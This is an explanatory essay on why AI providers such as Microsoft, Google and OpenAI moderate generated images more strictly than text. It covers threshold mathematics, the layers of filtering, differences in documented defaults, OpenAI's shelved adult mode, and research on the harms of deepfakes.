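# Why AI providers filter generated images more strictly than text

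## What a moderation threshold is and how text and images are checked

Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Microsoft offer AI models that generate text and images. They use automatic filters to score requests and outputs for forbidden content and block any that score too high. These companies often refuse to generate images of things they would allow in text, especially sexual content and depictions of real people.

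A service may write a sex scene between two fictional adults but refuse to generate a photorealistic picture of the same scene. The company may have different rules for text and images. Or it may have one rule but filter images more cautiously, because they carry risks that prose does not: a face may happen to match a living person's, the figures may not look adult, or a stranger who finds the file may mistake it for a photograph.

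OpenAI planned an "adult mode" for ChatGPT that would have allowed explicit text conversations for adults who passed an age check, but not explicit images, audio or video, according to Parameter's *OpenAI Scraps Adult Chatbot Feature and Sora Video App in Major Pivot*. The company dropped the plan in March 2026. Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026) attributes this to safety worries among investors and staff, and to an age-prediction system that erred more than 10% of the time. The project still had no launch date in September, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), a Brazilian newspaper article.

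"Stricter" image filtering can mean four things. The content policy, which is the written rule on what content is forbidden, may forbid more in images than in text. For example, a company can forbid explicit pictures while permitting explicit prose. The moderation threshold, which is the score or severity level at which a filter blocks content, may be lower for images, so the filter blocks more even where the written rule is the same for both media. Images may also have to pass more layers of checking. Finally, customers may have less freedom to loosen the settings. Developers who build products on these models can relax many filters, but providers lock some of them.

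A provider can be stricter in one of these senses but not in another. On the Azure service through which it sells OpenAI's models, Microsoft sets the same default severity threshold for sexual content in text and in generated images, but it also screens image prompts for public figures, a check it does not list for text. For users, a narrower policy blocks explicit pictures every time, while a lower threshold also occasionally blocks pictures that the policy allows, such as one of a couple kissing.

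### What the filter measures

A filter uses a model called a classifier to score text or images for forbidden content. The score can represent either severity, which is how bad the content would be on the provider's scale, or probability of violation, which is how likely the content is to break the policy at all, however serious the breach.

Google's *Safety settings*, the documentation for developers who use its Gemini models, uses the sentences "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up" to distinguish the probability that content is unsafe from its severity. Google explains that the first might have the higher probability of being unsafe, but a reader might well consider the second more severe. Gemini's adjustable filters rate probability as negligible, low, medium or high and block content based only on that rating. A developer who blocks content rated "medium" or higher could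 therefore block the first sentence and allow the second.

Microsoft's filters instead grade severity as safe, low, medium or high, so "medium" means different things at the two companies. A medium threshold based on probability would block an image that almost certainly breaks the rules but only mildly, while one based on severity would allow it. Microsoft also defines each level separately for text and images, so "medium" doesn't mean exactly the same thing for both.

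Engineers judge a filter by its mistakes. Recall is the share of violating items that the filter catches, and precision is the share of blocked items that actually violate the policy. Over-blocking means refusing or filtering content that the policy allows.

Suppose 100 out of 1,000 requests break the policy. The filter blocks 120 requests, 90 of which are violations, so its recall is 90% and its precision is 75%. The other 30 blocked requests were acceptable. If the company lowers the threshold and the filter now blocks 200 requests, including 97 of the violations, recall rises to 97%, but precision falls to 48.5% and the number of wrongly blocked requests rises from 30 to 103. The classifier itself hasn't improved, so the company has reduced one kind of error by increasing the other.

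Precision also depends on how common violations are. The filter in its original setting wrongly blocked 30 of 900 innocent requests, about 3.3%. If only 1,000 in a million requests are violations, the same filter catches 900 of them but wrongly blocks about 33,000 innocent requests, so its precision drops below 3%. Users make 4 billion pictures a week with OpenAI's tools, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), so one wrong block for every hundred pictures would mean about 40 million a week.

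### The layers of checking

Several filters usually check an image request in sequence. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), a safety document published with the model in September, describes their order.

Before a request reaches the image model, a language model in the chat system checks it against the policy and refuses it if it finds a breach. This refusal is separate from the filters that a customer can configure. When a developer complained that an Azure model kept declining requests even with the content filters off, Jha (2025), a moderator on Microsoft's support forum, answered that the model itself was probably refusing. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) also describes a "thinking" mode trained to turn a violating request into a safe one instead of refusing it, so a user who asks for a sex scene might receive an image of a clothed couple.

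Next, in input blocking, a monitor checks everything the user has supplied. In OpenAI's system, the monitor is a model that reads both text and images. It has to check them together because an edit can be harmful even when neither the text nor the image is harmful alone. For example, "Change her outfit to a bikini" is an ordinary instruction for a drawing, but it is harmful when the uploaded image is a photograph of a classmate.

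If the input passes, the image model generates the picture. The next step is output blocking, in which the monitor examines the picture and withholds it if it breaks the policy. This last check catches violations that cannot be detected from the prompt. An innocent prompt can produce a nude figure by accident, and a user can word a request so that its meaning appears only in the picture. OpenAI calls the checks on the request the prompt layer and the check on the picture the image layer.

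Adding a layer works much like lowering the threshold, because it catches more violations but also blocks more innocent requests. If two layers each caught 80% of violations and erred independently, together they would catch 96%. If each also wrongly blocked 2% of innocent requests, together they would block almost 4%. Real layers overlap, since a blatant prompt tends to produce a blatant picture, so a second layer adds fewer catches and fewer wrongful blocks than this. In OpenAI's test of Images 2.0, the image layer caught 598 of 685 violating pictures. The prompt layer, which caught 529 of the 685 when measured alone, caught 60 of the 87 that the image layer missed.

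Text goes through the same sequence, but the end differs considerably because chat services usually stream text, showing it as the model writes it. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025), a paper on stopping harmful answers midway, notes that a filter which waits for the complete answer either lets harmful words reach the user first or delays the service. Microsoft's *Content streaming* guide explains that Azure, by default, holds text back in chunks and checks each chunk before releasing it. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes the same default for Amazon's Bedrock service, which adds some delay. Microsoft's customers can also choose to show text at once while the filter runs alongside, but the signal to stop may then come up to about 1,000 characters after the violating passage, so the user may already have read much of a sex scene.

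Even a filter that holds text back has to judge an unfinished story. A paragraph that leads up to a sex scene may contain nothing forbidden yet. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) proposes a filter that forecasts how harmful the likely continuations are, so that it can act before forbidden text appears. This problem is largely absent for images. The user is already waiting for the image and has little use for half of it, so the provider can hold the file a moment longer and check it whole. Part of the difference between the two media is therefore engineering convenience, because waiting for a complete final check inconveniences users less with a picture than with a page of text.

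### When it pays to block

A filter that outputs a probability needs a threshold above which it blocks an item. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the standard derivation of this threshold. Let *p* be the probability that an item violates the policy, *W* the loss from a wrong block and *M* the loss from a miss. Assume that correct decisions cause no loss.

If the service blocks the item, it makes a mistake only when the item is innocent, which happens with probability 1 − *p*. The expected cost of blocking is (1 − *p*) × *W*. If the service lets the item through, it makes a mistake only when the item is violating, and the expected cost is *p* × *M*. Blocking is the cheaper choice when

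*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *W*,

which rearranges to

*p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*).

If a miss and a wrong block are equally bad, the threshold is 0.50, and the service blocks whatever is more likely than not to be violating. To use invented ratios, if a miss is four times as bad as a wrong block, the threshold is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.20, and if it is nineteen times as bad, the threshold is 1/(1 + 19), or 0.05. Suppose the company applies the first ratio to the written sex scene and the second to the photorealistic one, and the classifier gives each a probability of 0.10. Under the same rule, the service delivers the prose because 0.10 is below 0.20, and blocks the picture because 0.10 is above 0.05.

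About nineteen in twenty items that score just above the 0.05 threshold break no rule. The service blocks them anyway, because allowing one violation would be much worse than blocking one harmless item. Elkan gives the example of a bank that declines a large card payment even though the payment is most likely legitimate. A user whose content is blocked this way will think the filter is broken, when it may be working as its owner intended.

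Only the ratio of *M* to *W* matters, so a company can justify a lower threshold for pictures if a missed picture does more damage than a missed text, or if a wrongly refused picture harms the user less than a wrongly refused text. Greater harm per picture and greater legal exposure both raise *M*. A less accurate classifier gives more items middling probabilities, which leads to more mistakes at any threshold, but if its probabilities are well calibrated, the threshold itself doesn't need to change. The decision depends on both severity and probability, so the slashing robot may deserve blocking before the punching one despite a lower *p*, if missing it would do more harm.

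The rule works as intended only if scores are calibrated, meaning that one in five items scoring 0.20 should actually be violating. A classifier can rank items correctly by risk and still be poorly calibrated, as *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found for some of the strongest text filters it compared. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, tested six general-purpose language models as text moderators and found all of them overconfident. Hu corrected the scores with temperature scaling, which divides each score's log-odds by a single number fitted on held-out examples. The fitted numbers ranged from 2.7 to 9.0. Even the smallest of these corrections raises a raw score of 0.05 to about 0.25, so a service that used raw scores and intended to block items above 0.20 would let that item through.

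Calibration also holds only for a particular mix of traffic. About half of Hu's test items were harmful. If a score of 0.50 was correct on such a test set, it corresponds to a probability of about 0.01 on a service where one request in a hundred breaks the rules, by Elkan's adjustment for a change in the base rate. In practice, teams often tune the threshold on a sample of labelled content instead, until it meets a target for recall, precision or cost, which works as long as the sample resembles the traffic. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) takes this approach.

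The other assumption, that *W* and *M* can be put on one scale, is harder to meet. Costs need not be money, as Elkan notes, but they must share a baseline, and moderation has no obvious one. A bank knows what a fraudulent payment costs it, but *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) observes that there is no external record of the cost of getting a borderline moderation case wrong. The paper still argues for using rough costs, because treating every error as equally bad is also a choice of costs, and usually a worse one. It suggests estimating them partly from how much annotators disagree. If ten annotators split six to four on a comment, either verdict is defensible, but if all ten agree, a wrong verdict is a clear failure.

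The two kinds of error also harm different people. A wrong block mostly harms the user who wanted the picture. A miss may harm someone who never used the service, such as a woman whose face appears in the result, and some of the harm reaches the company as lawsuits and bad press. A company that counts only its own losses may therefore arrive at a different ratio from a regulator who counts everyone's, even with the same classifier and formula.

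## How providers' rules for text and images differ

Microsoft, Google and OpenAI all treat images more cautiously than text in some way, but their written rules on sexual content are much the same for both. Most of the difference lies in filter settings and in extra checks on images of people. The evidence comes largely from the companies' own documentation, which gives default settings but not refusal rates. Refusal rates also depend on how cautious the model itself is, so a model with its filters off may refuse more requests than another with its filters on.

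### Microsoft: one service, two sets of defaults

Developers who use OpenAI's models through Azure manage them in a web portal called Foundry, which has a classic and a newer version. Microsoft's documentation for the two versions is inconsistent about whether generated images face a lower filtering threshold than text.

Microsoft's documentation for the classic portal lists a default threshold of Medium for text and Low for image generation in all four harm categories: hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm. Under these defaults, a picture graded low would be blocked, though a paragraph with the same grade would pass. Microsoft's newer documentation lists Medium for both. In both versions, the thresholds apply to the prompt as well as the output.

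Neither version mentions a change. Microsoft may have raised the threshold for images at some point, or the two portals may have different defaults. Customers can also change the settings for each model they deploy, so the documentation doesn't show which settings any particular product built on Azure uses.

Even in Azure's classic portal, the stricter setting applies only to image generation. Chat models that accept images and answer in text have the same Medium threshold as text-only models. For Meta's Llama 3.2 vision models (11 billion and 90 billion parameters), the filters check only text, not uploaded images.

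The extra checks are the same in both versions. Image models have four that text models lack:

- deceptive pictures of political candidates
- depictions of public figures
- protected art and studio characters
- profanity

All four checks apply to the prompt, and Microsoft lists no matching check on the finished picture. A request that names a senator can trigger the public-figure check, but if a vague prompt happens to produce the senator's face, nothing on this list would catch it. The difference between text and images is clearest for profanity, which Microsoft checks for in image prompts but, by default, not in chat messages.

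Two checks apply only to text and look for protected text and protected code in the model's answers. Microsoft also attaches content credentials to generated images. These are records in the file that identify the picture as AI-made, but they don't block anything. In the classic portal, as a further safeguard, Azure rewrites every prompt for OpenAI's older image model, DALL-E, before it reaches the model, partly to deal with requests for public figures, political candidates and protected material. A user may therefore get a milder picture than the one requested, without any refusal.

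### When "Medium" means two things

Text and images can be treated differently even at the same threshold, because the grades differ between the two. Microsoft defines the grades for sexual content roughly as follows.

| Grade | Text | Image |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Sexual terms in education, medicine or news; mentions of romantic relationships | Non-sexual nudity; hugging; kissing without tongue or nudity |
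| Low | Mentions of sex scenes in fiction; personal sexual problems, with some graphic content | Fashion modelling; racy display; nudity in artwork |
| Medium | Sexual arousal and activity in explicit, graphic terms; advertisements for sex toys | Erotic scenes with nude or semi-nude people but no visible penetration; pole dancing |
| High | Detailed descriptions of sexual activity; sexual violence | Detailed depictions of sexual organs and acts |

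Suppose a novelist writes that two characters slept together and asks for an illustration of it. The sentence mentions a sex scene in fiction, so its severity is Low and it passes a Medium threshold. Microsoft's example of a Medium image is partly hidden but clearly present intercourse, so the illustration fails the same threshold even if a sheet covers most of the scene. Some of this gap arises because prose can mention an event without describing it, while a picture of the event has to show something.

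Microsoft also rates violence and self-harm more severely in images than in text. In text, a violent or graphic scene in a novel or game is Low as long as it doesn't glorify the violence. In images, a crime or death scene is Medium, though violence that looks unrealistic is Low. A realistic illustration of a murder scene would therefore fail the filter even if a detective story could describe the same scene. The difference is larger for self-harm. A fictional character's suicide is Low in text, but suicide is High in images, where only self-harm that looks unrealistic is Low.

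Microsoft's image rules aren't always stricter than its text rules. A written account of a visit to a strip club is Medium, the same grade as a picture of pole dancing. Non-sexual nudity and ordinary kisses are Safe in pictures, so a filter that blocks a picture of a couple kissing is wrong by Microsoft's own standard. The image definitions also overlap. Nudity in artwork is Low and "soft nudity in artwork" is Medium, so it is unclear which grade a painted nude should get. If the filter's threshold is Medium, that grade decides whether the customer sees the picture.

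Image filtering becomes much stricter when the threshold is Low, as it is in the classic portal. Under Microsoft's definitions, it would block fashion photography and nearly all nude art. It would also block a poster for a "No Hate Speech" campaign, because the Low grade for hateful images includes positive messages about identity groups. The Low grade for text also includes such messages, but they pass because the text threshold is Medium.

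Azure blocks explicit sexual content in both text and images by default, although such services are commonly thought to allow it in text. Microsoft's example of Medium-severity text is "We both climaxed at the same time," which a default deployment blocks even though it is tamer than many published romance novels. A developer who wants explicit prose has to loosen the text filter, just as one who wants erotic pictures has to loosen the image filter.

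### Google: text filters off, image filters on

Google's defaults for text and images differ more. Its adjustable filters for Gemini cover harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content, dangerous content and attempts to bypass the safeguards. Google leaves all of them off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models because, it says, the models are safe enough by themselves for most uses. Developers can't adjust or turn off the separate protections against core harms, such as content that endangers children.

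With the filters off, the model can still decline to write sexual content, and the written policy still applies. Google Cloud, which sells image generation to businesses through Vertex AI, tells customers to follow Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy, which forbids sexually explicit content and non-consensual intimate images. The policy covers Google's generative AI in general, so it doesn't give blanket permission for explicit prose either. Text and images differ in how many technical controls Google uses to enforce the ban.

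Google Cloud's error codes for image generation identify which filter blocked a request and whether it acted on the prompt or the finished picture. The filters for sexual content, violence, hate, celebrities and children can act at either stage, while those for toxic or vulgar language, personal information and dangerous content act only on the prompt. The face filter acts only on the picture, which makes sense because a prompt such as "a busy street market" doesn't mention faces but will almost certainly produce some.

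Google's celebrity filter targets photorealistic images, which viewers could mistake for photographs, so a caricature of an actor falls outside its description. The filter is also broader than Microsoft's public-figure check because it can detect a famous face in the output even when the prompt names nobody.

Developers don't get a block code for every refusal. The software returns one when a filter causes the refusal, but when the image model itself declines, it usually replies in ordinary text that it can't generate unsafe images, and the software records a normal finish. A developer who counts only block codes would therefore underestimate how often users don't get an image.

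Imagen, Google's dedicated image model, has settings that are easier to compare with Gemini's text filters. According to Google Cloud's *Configure Responsible AI safety settings*, developers can choose from three levels of blocking:

- "block low and above", the strictest
- "block medium and above", the default
- "block only high", which Google warns may let through more objectionable content

Google calls the first of these the "highest" safety threshold, although it blocks at the lowest rating. Gemini's text filters offer the same three levels plus a fourth, "off", which is the default. Imagen doesn't list an "off" option. So a developer who changes nothing gets a filter on pictures but not on text, and even the loosest settings keep some filtering on pictures.

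In Imagen, developers can also choose whether to allow people of all ages in generated images, allow only adults, or exclude people and faces altogether. Gemini's text filters have no equivalent setting for the people in a story.

The newer Imagen 4 generation models allow people of all ages by default, whereas most other Imagen models allow only adults by default. Google describes the adults-only setting as including celebrities, which seems to conflict with a celebrity filter elsewhere on the same platform. Perhaps the filter depends on the model or on the customer's permissions, since Google mentions allowlisting for pictures of children, but Google doesn't explain in its documentation how the setting and the filter interact.

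The text defaults in this comparison come from Google's developer service for Gemini, and the image settings come from Google's cloud platform, so part of the gap may reflect different products and customers. Measuring the gap in practice would require sending the same requests for text and images through one service.

### OpenAI: one written rule for all media

OpenAI's main public rule on sexual content is in the Model Spec, its description of how it wants its models to behave. The rule has become more permissive since 2024, and at first OpenAI did not rule out sexual images. In May 2024, OpenAI's Joanne Jang said that deepfakes were "out of the question" and that the company was not trying to create AI pornography, Reason (2024) reported. Asked whether users might one day generate images that some would call pornographic, Jang answered that it depended on the definition of porn. She insisted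 on consent and respect for other people's rights, but did not distinguish between text and images.

OpenAI relaxed its Model Spec in February 2025. The document had previously prohibited all sexual content, according to Wilkins's *OpenAI Says It Will Move to Allow Smut*, which quotes the new wording: "only sexual content involving minors is considered prohibited." *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the AI commentator Mowshowitz, describes the document's three classes of content. Prohibited content is sexual content involving minors, which the model must not produce, or rework when a user supplies it. Restricted content includes hazardous information and sensitive personal data. Sensitive content includes erotica and gore, which the model may produce in appropriate contexts.

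That rule covered text, audio and images, so a novelist and an illustrator with equally serious purposes would have had the same claim to an exception. OpenAI also said it was exploring erotica for adults in ChatGPT and for developers, while keeping what InsideHook quotes as "a hard line" against sexual deepfakes and revenge porn. That limit applies to more than images, but it affects them far more than prose.

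One part of the 2025 rule does seem to fit text better than images. It let the model transform sensitive material the user supplies, for example by translating an explicit passage. The equivalent for images is editing an uploaded photograph, which may show a real person who never agreed to the edit. Allowing this is riskier than allowing translation, which is fairly safe, so OpenAI has to rely on its ban on deepfakes and its filters to distinguish the two cases.

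OpenAI published a new version of the Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the Spec is now organised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and minimising harm. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice, with the red lines unchanged. None of the sixteen headings in that comparison mentions sexual content. The single rule for all media has therefore probably survived, though its wording may have changed.

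The Model Spec is also a poor guide to what users can generate. It allowed written erotica in appropriate contexts from February 2025, but eight months later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was still announcing erotica as a future ChatGPT feature. OpenAI can make its product more cautious than the Model Spec requires, and its filters and separate rule on images of public figures can restrict users further.

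### The adult mode that would have split the rule

Unlike the Model Spec, OpenAI's planned adult mode would have distinguished between text and images. Altman announced it in October 2025 as a way to "treat adult users like adults". Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*, connects the plan to the relaxed Model Spec and reports that OpenAI meant to keep its limits on harmful uses such as deepfakes. ChatGPT would treat users as under 18 if the company couldn't confidently tell their age, but adults could prove their age to unlock the feature.

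An OpenAI spokesperson described the company's text-only adult mode as smut rather than pornography, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, which draws on reporting by The Wall Street Journal. Engadget gives no reason for limiting the feature to text. The spokesperson's distinction suggests that OpenAI saw written erotica as a familiar kind of fiction and explicit pictures as something different, but this is a guess.

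The objections that followed were mostly about the text. OpenAI's council of eight outside experts on wellbeing and AI unanimously warned that erotic chats could make people emotionally dependent on ChatGPT. One member, citing users who had killed themselves after becoming attached to the chatbot, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". This danger is, if anything, greater with text than with images, because an explicit picture can't reply to users or remember what they said.

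The council also warned that minors would find a way to access erotica. Engadget reports that OpenAI's age predictor at one point misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. Around 100 million teenagers use ChatGPT each week, so at that rate the predictor would have misclassified about 12 million of them, although many would never have asked for erotica. OpenAI replied that its predictor performed to industry standards and that no such system is foolproof.

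The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) gives a lower error rate, about 10%, but describes it as the share of all users whom the system could misclassify. The two figures measure different things, so both could be right. The 12% figure is more relevant to child safety because it counts only minors whom the system would have let through. OpenAI could have reduced it by treating more uncertain users as minors, but more adults would then have had to prove their age.

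OpenAI's engineers also had trouble with text, which was supposed to be easier than images. The company had built its models to avoid sexual content, and The Next Web reports that retraining them to produce it reliably was harder than expected. When the training data included sexual material, the models also produced scenes of bestiality and incest, which were difficult to filter out.

Some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for adult mode, a product with "relatively small upside". At the time, the company faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths. OpenAI had scheduled adult mode for December 2025, then for early 2026. When it shelved the feature, it said it would first do long-term research on the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment.

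In September, A Crítica found that people who asked ChatGPT for erotic content still ran into its existing limits, and by early December 2026 OpenAI had not launched a less restricted version for adults. *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (Elgan, 2026) describes a version for users OpenAI identifies as 13 to 17, which has tighter limits on explicit sexual content. OpenAI launched it on August 18, 2026, as part of its age-based approach.

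Elon Musk's xAI, a rival of OpenAI, has been looser with images. Its chatbot Grok offers an opt-in "Spicy Mode" that has no equivalent in Gemini, according to the video-software company invideo. In early 2026, Grok also placed few limits on image editing.

The table sorts the three larger providers' rules by the four meanings of "stricter".

| Are images treated more strictly? | Microsoft Azure | Google | OpenAI |
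|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower content policy | Partly: the definitions grade some scenes higher in pictures than in prose | Not for sexual content: the policy bans explicit material in general | Not in the 2025 Model Spec; the planned adult mode would have allowed explicit text only |
| Lower default threshold | Classic portal: yes, Low against Medium. Newer portal: no, both Medium | Yes: Gemini's text filters are off, while Imagen blocks "medium and above" | Unclear: the Model Spec sets no filter thresholds |
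| More checks | Yes: political candidates, public figures, studio characters and profanity | Yes: celebrities, children and faces | Partly: both media go through similar layers, but the image layer checks the whole picture before the user sees it |
| Less freedom to loosen | No clear difference: Microsoft describes all its default policies as configurable | Yes: text filters have an "off" setting and Imagen lists none | Adult mode would have let adults unlock text but not images |

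## Whether a generated image does more harm than a text

A common defence of stricter image filters is that a harmful picture does more damage than a harmful text. If that is true, the cost rule justifies a lower threshold for pictures. The argument makes four claims:

- Pictures provoke stronger reactions than words.
- People take a photorealistic picture as a record of something that happened.
- A sexual picture of a real person injures that person even when everyone knows it is fake.
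- A picture is complete when it appears, whereas harmful text often needs someone to act on it.

Each claim applies to a different kind of picture. A cartoon beheading may shock people, but nobody thinks it shows a real event. A fake photograph of a politician taking a bribe may fool people without shocking them. The claim with the best evidence is about sexual pictures of real people, which are only some of the pictures that image filters block.

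### Stronger reactions

In March 2025, OpenAI added image generation to ChatGPT through its GPT-4o model. Joanne Jang, who led the company's work on model behaviour, explained the rules for it in an essay, *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025). Under the heading "Images are visceral", she argued that images can delight and shock people in a way text can't, and that they work across language barriers. OpenAI's staff therefore felt that their policy decisions mattered more than at other launches.

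Jang nevertheless used the essay to defend looser rules. OpenAI was moving from blanket refusals in sensitive areas to a narrower focus on preventing real-world harm. Jang wrote that broad restrictions always feel safest and are the easiest to write, but that staff at an AI company shouldn't decide what people may create. As an example, she said staff sometimes asked whether anyone really needed better memes when the same memes could hurt people. Jang thought this was the wrong question because it requires people to justify small everyday pleasures against hypothetical worst cases, and because it leaves out everything people would have made if the company hadn't refused.

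Some of the old refusals were themselves insulting. The model used to decline requests to make a person in a picture look heavier or more Asian, which implied that being either was offensive. OpenAI also decided against a complete ban on swastikas, which appear in history lessons as well as propaganda. For public figures, it set up an opt-out list so that staff wouldn't have to judge who was important enough to protect. Jang described a policy of erring on the side of caution only for minors. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, welcomed the essay because OpenAI's earlier rules had seemed to impose San Francisco's values on the rest of the world.

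The opt-out list shows a limit of this approach. A senator's staff can find and use the list, but a student whose classmate uploads her photograph may never learn that the picture exists.

Jang's two points are compatible. If images are more powerful than text, a bad image does more harm, but a good one is also worth more to the person who asked for it. Suppose a missed violation is four times as bad as a wrong block, so the threshold for blocking is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.20. If vividness makes both errors twice as bad, the threshold is 2/(2 + 8), which is still 0.20. Vividness justifies a lower threshold only if it increases the harm of bad images by a larger factor than the value of good ones.

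Some evidence suggests that pictures provoke stronger reactions than text. *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* cites research in which videos, especially of injustice, drew more anger and sympathy than text with the same information, though it also cites a conflicting result. *Moral and Affective Film Set (MAAFS)*, which introduces a collection of film clips for psychology experiments, offers an explanation. Readers have to imagine what a text leaves out, while a picture or video supplies the details. Text is therefore more abstract, and psychologists have linked abstract thinking to milder moral judgements.

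But a strong reaction isn't always harmful. The first person to see a generated picture is usually the user who asked for it, and an adult who requests a gory battle scene has little reason to object to the gore. The harm falls mainly on people who didn't choose to look, such as a child or a stranger scrolling through a feed, and the filter can't detect whether the picture will reach them.

Strong reactions also don't necessarily change minds. In 2021, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues at MIT ran two survey experiments with 7,609 Americans, using 48 political advertisements and 24 popular YouTube clips about Covid-19. Participants watched a clip, read its transcript or received no information. According to MIT News' *Is watching believing?*, participants were modestly more likely to believe that events had happened when they watched them on video than when they read about them. Video's advantage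 over text in changing their attitudes and behaviour was only a third as large.

The researchers called this advantage "minimal", but MIT News also reports that the gap between no information and the transcript was as large as the gap between the transcript and the video. Taken literally, this makes video about twice as persuasive as text, so "minimal" presumably means that both effects were small. The participants also had to look at whatever the researchers gave them. One of the researchers pointed out that on a real feed, a video may attract people who would have scrolled past a paragraph.

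### Pictures as records of fact

The philosopher Rini defends a version of the claim that people treat pictures as records, arguing that recordings act as "epistemic backstops". On this view, we can rely on what people tell us partly because a recording might expose a lie, and convincing fakes would weaken that check. Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, disagrees that recordings have this special role, arguing that deepfakes (AI-made or AI-altered pictures and recordings of people) are one source of misinformation among many and don't override all other evidence.

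Experiments on politicians mostly support Sorell. Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025), in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, made deepfakes with a professional actor and tested them in autumn 2020 on a nationally representative sample of 5,724 Americans. According to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, participants scrolled through a feed resembling Facebook, where some came across an invented scandal about Senator Elizabeth Warren. The scandal deceived 42% of those who saw it on video, 44% of those who heard it as audio and 42% of those who read it. The video worsened feelings towards Warren slightly more than the other versions did, but the difference was not significant.

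In a second task, the same people had to pick out the deepfakes among eight news clips. Only 21% identified a fake in which Hillary Clinton made an unremarkable point about her opponent's tax plan, but 89% identified one in which Donald Trump resigned. They seem to have judged the clips partly by how plausible the events were, much as readers judge headlines.

Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, found the opposite in an experiment with 2,085 people. Fake videos suggesting a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal did substantial damage to an innocent politician's reputation, while text-only fakes did not. The videos affected people's attitudes, emotions and voting intentions. Barari and colleagues measured feelings towards Warren as well as belief, so the different results can't be explained entirely by Dan measuring damage rather than belief. Dan also found that crudely edited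 videos did as much harm as AI-made ones, and that a journalist's fact-check greatly reduced or removed the damage.

Other comparisons are just as divided. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* (Ching, Twomey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 22 studies of deepfakes, only six of which compared them with other formats, such as text. In two, deepfakes were no better than text at creating false memories. In another two, people found them no more credible than text, and in the last two, more credible and more vivid. None of the 22 studies checked whether the effects lasted. In *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025), an experiment with 443 people, homemade deepfakes planted false memories of political scandals and in some cases reduced intentions to vote for the politician by up to 20%, but simple text was often just as effective.

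Most of this research is on video, but the filters at issue mainly judge still pictures. Ching and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which photographs were no better than written accounts at planting false memories, perhaps because people process a story more deeply. They also cite a study in which people found a false text more credible with a doctored photo than without one. So still pictures may add some credibility, but the evidence doesn't show a large or reliable advantage.

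Realism may still matter. The experiments tested fakes of politicians, about whom voters already have opinions and can find news coverage. A fake nude of a 15-year-old gets no such coverage, and her classmates may have no good way to check whether it is real. Image generators have also improved a great deal since 2020, though so have the models that write false text.

### Pictures that injure even as known fakes

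The best evidence on the harm done by sexual images comes from the people depicted in them. Flynn, Eaton and colleagues (2026), in *There is nothing fake about the harm*, interviewed 25 Australian adults in June 2024. Fifteen had been targets of sexual deepfakes or of threats to make or share them, and ten had made, shared or threatened to share them. The targets described anxiety, depression, shame and withdrawal from social life. One woman said she felt violated, exposed and betrayed. Another gave up social media and group chats, and others became careful about who could see photographs of them.

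Some of these harms depend on people believing the picture is real. Fake pictures of one woman appeared on a false page on OnlyFans, a subscription site known for sexual content. Her manager had followed the page and assumed it was her side job, so she had to tell him it wasn't hers. Several women worried about having to prove that a picture was fake, a harm that Flynn and colleagues say genuine intimate images don't cause. One woman couldn't see how she would convince a police officer. The man who had made the pictures told her that nobody else would know whether they showed her.

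This complicates the claim that a sexual picture injures its subject even when everyone knows it is fake. If everyone knew, the woman's manager wouldn't have been misled and nobody would need to prove anything. She would still feel violated, because someone has turned her likeness into sexual material without her consent. Creatives Unite's *How AI-generated sexual images cause real harm* compares this with the fear people feel looking down from a tall building even though they know they are safe. The picture is based on a real photograph and looks like the person's own body, so knowing it is fake doesn't stop the humiliation.

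Research on other groups supports the same conclusion. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) reports that victims feel humiliated and lose a sense of control over their image even when the material is entirely synthetic, though it is not yet clear whether such material causes a distinct kind of trauma. Kugler and Pace (2021), in *Deepfake Privacy*, found that Americans thought nonconsensual pornographic deepfakes were just as wrong when labelled as fictional, although labels made a considerable difference to their judgement of other deepfakes. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes a study of more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands in which deepfakes hurt politicians' reputations even when viewers realised the videos were fake.

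Thorn, an organisation that works against child sexual abuse, surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 for *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025). Of these, 84% said that deepfake nudes harm the person shown. Asked why, 31% of that group mentioned emotional and psychological effects, 30% mentioned reputation and 25% mentioned people believing the picture was real. Of the whole sample, 9% said the pictures did no harm, most often because they were fake. One 16-year-old girl said that once everyone knows this, "all feelings of panic and fear are gone". Among those who saw no harm or thought it depended on the situation, 40% said they would be more likely to see harm if viewers believed the picture was real.

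Her view deserves some weight, since a known fake is probably less damaging than one that people believe. But few targets can count on viewers knowing that an image is fake, because pictures spread further than explanations. Opinion surveys are also a poor measure of how much a target suffers. Flynn and colleagues report that an earlier experiment, Eaton, Scott and colleagues' *Perceptions of sexualized deepfake abuse across three nations* (2025), found that people thought male targets were harmed less than female ones, and Black women less than Asian or white women. In a British survey described in *New research highlights public attitudes towards non consensual sexual deepfakes*, 92% agreed that sexual deepfakes are harmful, but many thought that crimes such as phone theft do more damage.

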